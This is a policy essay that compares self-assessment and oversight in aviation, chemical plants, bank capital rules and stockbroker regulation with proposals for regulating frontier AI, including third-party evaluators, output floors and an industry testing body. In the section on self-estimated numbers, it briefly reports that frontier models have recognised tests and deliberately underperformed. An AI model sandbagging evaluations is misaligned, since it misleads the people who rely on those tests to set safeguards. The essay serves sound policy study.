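After investigating the door-plug accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had not given its workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow the removal process reliably. Boeing's voluntary safety management system (SMS) had failed to find and reduce the risk. The NTSB also blamed the FAA, whose audits had missed repeated problems with the same process. However, the accident is not a fair test of a mandatory SMS, because the FAA wasn't yet formally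 overseeing Boeing's.

Established manufacturers had to submit implementation plans by November 2024 and, as of August 2026, had until 28 May 2027 to implement an SMS under Part 5. Those that both design and build a product must also send the FAA a summary of employees' confidential reports every six months. This seems especially useful because it gives the regulator information that managers might otherwise withhold. Nobody yet knows whether mandatory systems will make manufacturers safer.

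### Process safety management

Chemical plant operators have had a similar duty for much longer. A gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 in 1989. Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, to write a rule to prevent major chemical accidents, and OSHA issued the Process Safety Management (PSM) standard in 1992.

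PSM applies to plants that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. It has 14 elements:

- Employee participation
- Process safety information
- Process hazard analysis
- Operating procedures
- Training
- Contractors
- Safety review before start-up
- Mechanical integrity
- Permits for work that could cause a fire
- Management of change
- Incident investigation
- Emergency planning
- Compliance audits
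- Access to trade secrets for those who need it

Most of the rule depends on the hazard analysis, in which a team that includes engineers and at least one employee who knows the process must work out what could go wrong. In one common method, the team asks what would happen if each part of the plant had too much flow, too little, or none. The employer must promptly resolve the team's recommendations and document what it did. It must also update the analysis at least every five years and audit its own compliance every three.

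The employer keeps all this at the plant and doesn't need OSHA to approve it. OSHA can inspect, and can fine an employer that has no hazard analysis or doesn't implement its written procedures. That makes PSM the closest match to California's SB 53 among the older regimes. But PSM is stricter in some ways, since OSHA has inspectors and the rule sets out in detail how to do the analysis.

### Texas City

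BP's refinery at Texas City, near Houston, had hazard analyses, written procedures and audits. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting one of its units pumped flammable liquid into a tower for hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack that was open to the air, and its vapour caught fire. The explosion killed 15 contractors in or near temporary trailers close to the stack and injured about 180 others.

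The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its findings in 2007. The written start-up procedure required checks on instruments and alarms, but a supervisor stopped them because there wasn't time, then initialled the form as though they had been completed. The tower's level gauge wrongly showed the liquid falling as the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm failed. Operators had often overfilled the tower in earlier start-ups, but managers hadn't investigated. BP's review of where to put the trailers had left safety questions open, but contractors moved in anyway.

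The refinery's injury rate had been improving. A separate panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken low rates of ordinary injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions. Consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the accident found that many workers feared a catastrophe.

OSHA could have challenged the paperwork but rarely examined it closely. Between 1995 and 2005 it carried out only nine PSM inspections of its most thorough kind nationwide, none at a refinery. In 1992, when another company owned the Texas City refinery, OSHA had cited a similar vent stack there as unsafe, but it dropped the citation in a settlement. After the explosion OSHA fined BP $21 million and began a national programme of refinery inspections.

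Prior acceptance might have forced BP to replace the vent stack before the accident, since a competent reviewer could have recognised that it was dangerous. It probably wouldn't have stopped the supervisor from signing off checks that hadn't been done. To prevent that, OSHA needed inspectors who compared the records with what people were doing in the plant.

### Does a duty to plan reduce harm?

The best statistical evidence comes from pollution regulation. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied fourteen states with planning laws like the Massachusetts one on toxic chemicals. It used records from about 31,000 plants to compare changes in toxic releases in those states with changes elsewhere. Releases fell by roughly 30% more under the planning laws, though the effect seemed to fade after about six years.

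That is a large effect for a law that only requires a plan. It fits Coglianese and Lazer's point that planning can reveal improvements that pay for themselves. That would also explain why the effect faded, since a factory runs out of cheap improvements. The comparison with other states removes the national trend, but states that pass such laws may differ in other ways. The factories also reported their own releases and didn't have to report a chemical if they used less than a threshold amount. In later work, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants that dropped below the threshold.

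I expect the result to carry over poorly to disaster prevention, because a factory can measure its waste every year and save money by producing less of it, while a refinery can usually save time by skipping an alarm check without consequences. But we can't settle this from the record.

OSHA's rule still has the same 14 elements, despite attempts to modernise it after a fertiliser explosion killed 15 people in West, Texas, in 2013. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel programme to protect people living near plants. It tightened that programme in 2017, loosened it in 2019 and tightened it again in 2024, adding requirements for outside audits after accidents and, at some plants, studies of safer technologies. In March 2025, under a new administration, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2024 changes. Companies have therefore had good reason to wait before spending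 money on new requirements.

### What would an FAA for AI borrow?

In June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. It argued that transparency laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough. Developers of powerful models would have to let qualified third parties test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Either an agency or government-authorised private organisations could do the testing.

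The detailed framework from Anthropic (2026) has much more in common with a safety management system than with type certification. The developer would write its own safety framework, follow it, and certify its compliance every year. It would also publish a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models would review it. The framework doesn't require the evaluator to approve each release.

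| | Type certification | Aviation SMS | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough | The FAA, through its standards | The company | The developer first, then an evaluator |
| Who checks | The FAA, or company staff acting for it | The company, under FAA oversight | The developer, an evaluator and an agency |
| Approval before use | Required for the design | Not generally required for the SMS | Not required for each model |
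| Power to stop the product | Yes | Comes from other aviation law | Yes, after certain violations |

The framework offers several options for how the agency could block models. Under one, the agency would have to show that a report was missing, that the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or that the developer or evaluator had itself found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own assessment of the risk wouldn't be enough. Under another, it would have to go to court. These limits protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but an agency in the FAA's position after the first MAX crash might need to act on its own judgement before anyone else had admitted a problem.

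Anthropic's framework improves on aviation's delegation in one respect, because its evaluators couldn't have a financial interest in the developer, whereas the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA worked for the company they were judging. Because developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic also suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the power to block releases in Anthropic's framework with OpenAI's rival plan, which gives the evaluator no such power.

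Critics suspect Anthropic's motives. An analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) suspected the proposal came from "a market leader that wants to freeze the market", but conceded that this was hard to prove. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

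The charge is plausible, but the framework's thresholds weaken it. The rules would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt. The burden would fall hardest on companies just above these thresholds, which would have to pay for evaluations and security with less revenue than Anthropic. A self-interested company can still propose a good rule, and it seems at least as important to ask whether Anthropic has left the agency too weak to regulate Anthropic.

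In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, including aircraft certification and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Governments tended to be more involved where risks were severe or uncertain, where checking was expensive, and where auditors needed sensitive information. Stein and colleagues therefore recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle simpler tests and reviews of a company's governance and security. The paper estimated that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public staff.

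The comparison of nine regimes didn't measure whether any of them worked. It assumed that a regime works better when its auditors suit the industry's risks, and it based its staffing estimate on a US industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so the estimate is probably too low now. Formal responsibility for a test also does little good without people who can understand the results. The comparison classed aviation as a regime with heavy public involvement, but the FAA had too little expertise on the 737 MAX to use its authority properly.

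There is a reasonable case for borrowing aviation's SMS requirement for frontier AI before borrowing product certification. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) recommends certifying developers' processes and continuous monitoring, because the science of testing models is immature and a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. The FAA can certify an aircraft against standards it has built up over decades, and no comparable standards exist for frontier AI. But aviation requires an SMS in addition to certification, and Boeing's record gives little reason to think an SMS alone would be enough.

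*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November, setting out principles for legislation that include evaluators embedded in AI companies with access like an employee's. This would help with the problem at Texas City, where the records made the plant look in better condition than it was, if the evaluators could report their findings to an agency able to act on them. Congress has not passed such a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that federal legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

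## Banks' own risk models under Basel II

Under Basel II, regulators let banks estimate some of the numbers that determine how much capital they must hold against losses. An AI developer is in a similar position when its own tests determine which safeguards a model needs. Banking also offers the best evidence on whether companies estimate honestly, because some loans default every year and researchers can compare those defaults with the banks' predictions.

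### Why banks must hold capital

A bank's capital is what would be left for its shareholders if it repaid everyone else. A bank with £100 million of loans that owes £95 million to depositors and other lenders has £5 million of capital, so it can lose £5 million and still pay its debts. "Holding" capital means financing part of the lending with shareholders' money, not keeping money in a vault.

Shareholders usually want less capital than would suit the public, because the same profit is a higher return on a smaller stake. An ordinary company with little capital has to pay more to borrow, but banks escape much of this pressure because governments protect depositors and often rescue banks. Taxpayers and the wider economy therefore bear much of the cost of a failure. Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, described capital rules as both a buffer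 against losses and a tax on risk, since riskier business requires more capital.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of national regulators, agreed the first international capital rules for banks in 1988. A bank needed capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, where a risk weight is the share of a loan's value that counts. Most mortgages had a risk weight of 50%, so a bank needed $4 million of capital for $100 million of mortgages. Nearly all company loans had a weight of 100%, however risky the company, which gave banks a reason to prefer riskier companies that paid more interest.

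Basel II, published in 2004, introduced the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Under the Bank for International Settlements rulebook, banks with a supervisor's approval "may rely on their own internal estimates of risk components". They also had to use those estimates in their lending decisions, which was supposed to make them estimate honestly. The approval step makes IRB stricter than California's SB 53, but supervisors approved a method, which the bank then used to produce new estimates year after year.

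### How one estimate changes the requirement

For mortgages, the formula is:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

In the Basel Committee's IRB approach, K is the capital required per unit lent. The bank supplies PD, the probability that a borrower defaults within a year, and LGD, the share of the loan that the bank loses after a default. R is a correlation that reflects how far borrowers get into trouble at the same time, as they do in a recession. The committee fixed R at 0.15 for mortgages. N is the normal distribution function and G is its inverse.

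The term beginning with N is the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. The formula subtracts PD because a bank should cover ordinary losses from its income and provisions. The risk weight is K multiplied by 12.5 (1 divided by 8%).

For 100 million of mortgages with a probability of default (PD) of 1% and a loss given default (LGD) of 20%, the Basel II formula gives a capital requirement (K) of 2.0%, or 2 million. The correlation R is 0.15 for mortgages, and G is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function N. G(PD) is −2.326 and √R × G(0.999) is 1.197. Adding these and dividing by √0.85 gives −1.225, and N(−1.225) is 11.0%. Subtracting PD and multiplying by LGD gives K.

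| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the very bad year | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| K | 2.01% | 1.25% |
| Risk weight | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Capital for 100 million of mortgages | 2.0 million | 1.25 million |

Halving PD therefore cuts the capital by 38%, although the loans are the same. Halving LGD would cut it by 50%. The official table in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) gives risk weights of 31.33% and 19.49% at an LGD of 25%, which match these results when scaled to an LGD of 20%.

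A bank can underestimate the probability of default (PD) on its loans without lying. A bank with 10,000 mortgages and a true PD of 1% should expect about 100 defaults in an average year, but it might see 50 in a good one. If its data come mostly from good years, it will estimate a PD of about 0.5%, and its supervisor will find it hard to prove that this is too low.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a fast-growing British mortgage lender. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank regulator, approved its use of the IRB approach on 29 June 2007. Less than four weeks later the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend, which it credited to Basel II, according to the company results quoted in *Northern Rock interesting angle* (2007). On 14 September customers began queuing to withdraw their money, in Britain's first bank run since Victorian times.

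The internal ratings-based (IRB) approach probably didn't cause the run on Northern Rock. The bank got most of its money from financial markets. Retail deposits funded only about 12% of its growth in 2006, and it relied on regularly selling bonds backed by its mortgages. Investors stopped buying such bonds in the summer of 2007. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* distinguishes two runs that followed, one by short-term market lenders and one by retail customers. The market lenders began to withdraw before customers started queuing, and that borrowing fell by £15 billion between June and December. Retail customers took out another £14 billion.

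The IRB formula measures losses from borrowers who default, but not the risk that a bank's own lenders will leave, which can make even a bank with sound mortgages run out of cash. More capital might have reassured some lenders, but the extra dividend was tiny compared with £15 billion. The FSA had approved the bank's model of credit losses but gave too little attention to the funding risk that brought the bank down. The Treasury Select Committee's *Fifth Report* mainly blamed the directors for a "reckless business model" that depended too much on market funding, but also found that the FSA had failed as a regulator.

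### Did banks' own models cause the 2008 crisis?

The internal ratings-based (IRB) approach came into use too late to explain the financial crisis. European banks began adopting it in 2007, and many started using the advanced version only in 2008. American regulators finished their version of the rules at the end of 2007, and no American bank was using it to set its capital when the crisis came. The risky American mortgages at the centre of the crisis were made under older rules.

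Two other programmes that Weber covers deserve more of the blame. Since 1996 banks had been allowed to use their own models to calculate the capital required for assets they traded, including mortgage securities. These models estimated likely losses from recent price movements, so a few calm years made the assets look safe and kept the capital requirement small. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, let the biggest investment banks join a voluntary programme in which they calculated capital with their own models. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which were both in the programme, collapsed in 2008. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed it that September and said the crisis had shown that voluntary regulation does not work.

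Even there, funding was a large part of the problem. Bear Stearns reported more capital than regulators required until the week it failed, when its short-term lenders stopped lending. So the 2008 crisis is weak evidence against IRB, and somewhat better evidence against letting companies measure their own trading risks using short historical records.

### Evidence that banks understated risk

The stronger case against IRB comes from Germany, where banks moved their loans to the new approach gradually, so economists could compare loans under the two systems. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found that banks systematically understated risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. An earlier version by Behn and colleagues reported that default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. The banks also charged higher interest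 on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the extra risk.

A recession doesn't easily explain why banks' default estimates were too low, because the related study *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability* found no such error for loans that stayed under the traditional approach, where the estimates didn't affect the capital requirement. In *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, a typical loan to a large company has a risk weight of 92% if its probability of default is 1% and 70% if it is 0.5%, so underestimating the probability by half a percentage point would reduce the required capital by about a quarter.

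In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans to governments, companies and other banks. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. These differences could change a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though the effect was much smaller for most banks. The committee also found that up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights between banks reflected real differences in their loans. The exercise shows inconsistency, some of which may be honest disagreement, whereas the German studies show a bias in the banks' favour.

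Andrew Haldane, then responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, argued in a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, that regulators should rely more on simple measures. He looked at about 100 large banks at the end of 2006 and found that the leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets, without risk weights) was better than the risk-weighted ratio at separating banks that later failed from those that survived. Complicated formulas need a lot of data to estimate, and banks have few records of severe crises.

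Defenders of models reply that simple rules encourage a different kind of gaming. If a government bond and a speculative property loan require the same capital, a bank has good reason to choose the loan. Basel II was meant to fix this fault in the 1988 rules. Haldane's comparison also came from a period when most regulators weren't enforcing a leverage ratio, and the ratio may predict less well once banks are trying to satisfy it. Since banks ranked borrowers fairly consistently in the 2013 exercise, there is a good case for keeping the models but limiting how far a low risk estimate can reduce a bank's capital requirement.

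Regulators have mostly done that. Basel III added a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, so a bank whose only assets were the 100 million of mortgages in the earlier example would need 3 million of capital whichever PD it chose. It also added an output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method gives. If the standard risk weight for these mortgages is 30%, as it is for a typical loan of 60% to 80% of a home's value, the floor is 72.5% of that, or 21.75%. The bank that claimed a PD of 0.5% would then need 1.74 million instead of 1.25 million under the risk-weighted rule.

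Regulators have been slow to introduce the output floor. The Basel Committee agreed it in 2017, but in the European Union it is only at 55% in 2026 and won't reach 72.5% until 2030. Britain plans to start in January 2027. American law went further in 2010 by requiring large banks to meet the ordinary minimum as well, so they can't use their own models to go below it.

### The self-estimated number in AI

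For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a borrower's probability of default (PD) is the result of a dangerous-capability test. If tests suggest that a model would give little help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer's safety framework may allow release with lighter safeguards. A low result saves money and time, just as a low PD does. The developer usually has more freedom than a bank because it also chooses the test and the threshold, whereas the Basel Committee wrote the internal ratings-based (IRB) formula.

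A developer can get a low score by not trying very hard to draw out what the model can do. Unlike a mortgage, a model can also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites experiments in which frontier models did this.

The German economists could check banks' estimates against actual defaults, but nobody can check an AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk by counting catastrophes. An outside tester can, however, repeat the developer's capability tests with more effort. An AI version of the output floor might therefore require safeguards that match the outside result whenever it shows more dangerous capabilities than the developer's own. Training compute is closer to the leverage ratio, because it is a crude measure that doesn't depend on how dangerous the developer thinks its model is. SB 53 uses training compute to decide which models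 are covered, but not how strong their safeguards must be.

Mehta proposes a more elaborate system for models that developers use internally. Its main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. A second measure counts the hours experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, with an hour using only the public interface counting for a fifth of an hour with full access to the model's internals. A third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Worse results trigger bigger "buffers", meaning stronger controls such as isolating the model from networks or requiring more independent audits.

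Developers could game these measures too. The first measure multiplies its component scores, so a developer that rates its model's autonomy at 0.4 instead of 0.8 halves the result. Mehta recognises this and proposes the remedies used in banking: standard tables for assigning the scores, publication of both the developer's result and the standard one, and outside audits. The autonomy score is also relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so an older model's score falls when a rival releases a more autonomous one, even though the older model is no safer.

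Mehta acknowledges that the analogy with banking has limits. An auditor can check a bank's accounts, but there is no similar account of an AI model's capability. AI also changes within weeks or months, and no equivalent of a central bank can step in after a dangerous model has spread. Mehta treats the measures as ones to test in a pilot, which seems right because, with no record of outcomes to calibrate them, a precise-looking ratio could easily make people overconfident.

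### Supervisors who know the company

Bank supervisors investigate banks directly as well as applying formulas. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important American banking groups. Banks report to their supervisors as often as daily, and supervisors can ask for other documents, question staff and investigate anything that looks odd. Companies find this kind of open-ended questioning much harder to prepare for than a fixed test.

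This kind of supervision suits frontier AI quite well. There are only a handful of leading developers, so a regulator could assign a team to each. Much of the danger may also arise inside the company before any release, when a developer uses its newest model to build the next one. Supervisors could work from outside the company, as British bank supervisors generally do, rather than on site like American nuclear inspectors. But they would still need access to test results, records of what models did, and sometimes the models themselves.

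Years of close contact can also lead to regulatory capture, and supervisors who find a problem may still fail to make the company fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses but were too slow to force changes.

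The embedded evaluators Dario Amodei proposes would have some of a bank supervisor's access. According to Amodei, Anthropic has voluntarily committed to such evaluators and begun working with them, and a White House accord has encouraged other developers to do something similar. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can presumably also remove them. Amodei accepts that voluntary measures aren't enough, and Stanton quotes the warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Amodei's proposed law would make evaluators compulsory and separately give the government power to block a model. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that the power to block matters at least as much as compulsory evaluators.

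### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed that a new industry-funded body test AI models. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The plan deals most directly with self-estimated numbers by having the body eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

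Every brokerage firm must join FINRA, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA writes the rules, inspects members and can expel them, while the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas wants Congress to give the Frontier Model Forum similar powers under a new agency. Every developer would face the same requirements, so none would lose customers by being careful, and the law would protect developers from antitrust claims when they agreed on safety rules.

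The proposal quickly won support from Microsoft's chief executive and others. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC. It also describes complaints that FINRA is too easy on the firms that fund it. A former head of enforcement said its fines were so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than comply. SLCG, a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved FINRA's new "restricted" label, but FINRA didn't apply the label to any of them in the first year. SLCG's line of work may give it a reason to be critical, but this is still a poor first-year record.

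An AI body would be more exposed to this problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 members and can risk offending one. Thomas expects an AI body to have about a dozen, each with a seat on the board, and a few would probably pay most of the budget. Thomas argues that independent directors and a willing agency could resist these companies, and that a small industry is easier to watch. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on a strong government agency, and much of the plan's political appeal is that it avoids the need for one. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected to the plan starting as voluntary and asked for a clear route to mandatory rules.

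The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published the legal objection that Congress can let a private body help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final say over decisions that could shut a company out of the market. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could block a release would need similar supervision, and the more supervision it gets, the more it resembles the slow government agency it was meant to replace. The SEC's history fits this pattern, since it began as a reserve power behind the stock exchanges and Congress greatly expanded its authority over them in 1975.

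Cato's alternative is several specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biology. Federal agencies would make or promptly review any decision to block a model. This would put more expertise behind each test, but a frontier model can pose all these dangers at once, and no existing agency is obviously suited to handling the risk of losing control of one. The legal objection applies mainly to the power to punish or block, so a private body could still design and run tests while an agency decided how to respond to the results. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, similarly sees a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies alongside public oversight. Cato concedes that some of the SEC's growth was justified. Congress expanded the SEC's powers because self-regulation had left gaps,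 so greater federal control over an AI body might be a sign that the government was correcting mistakes.
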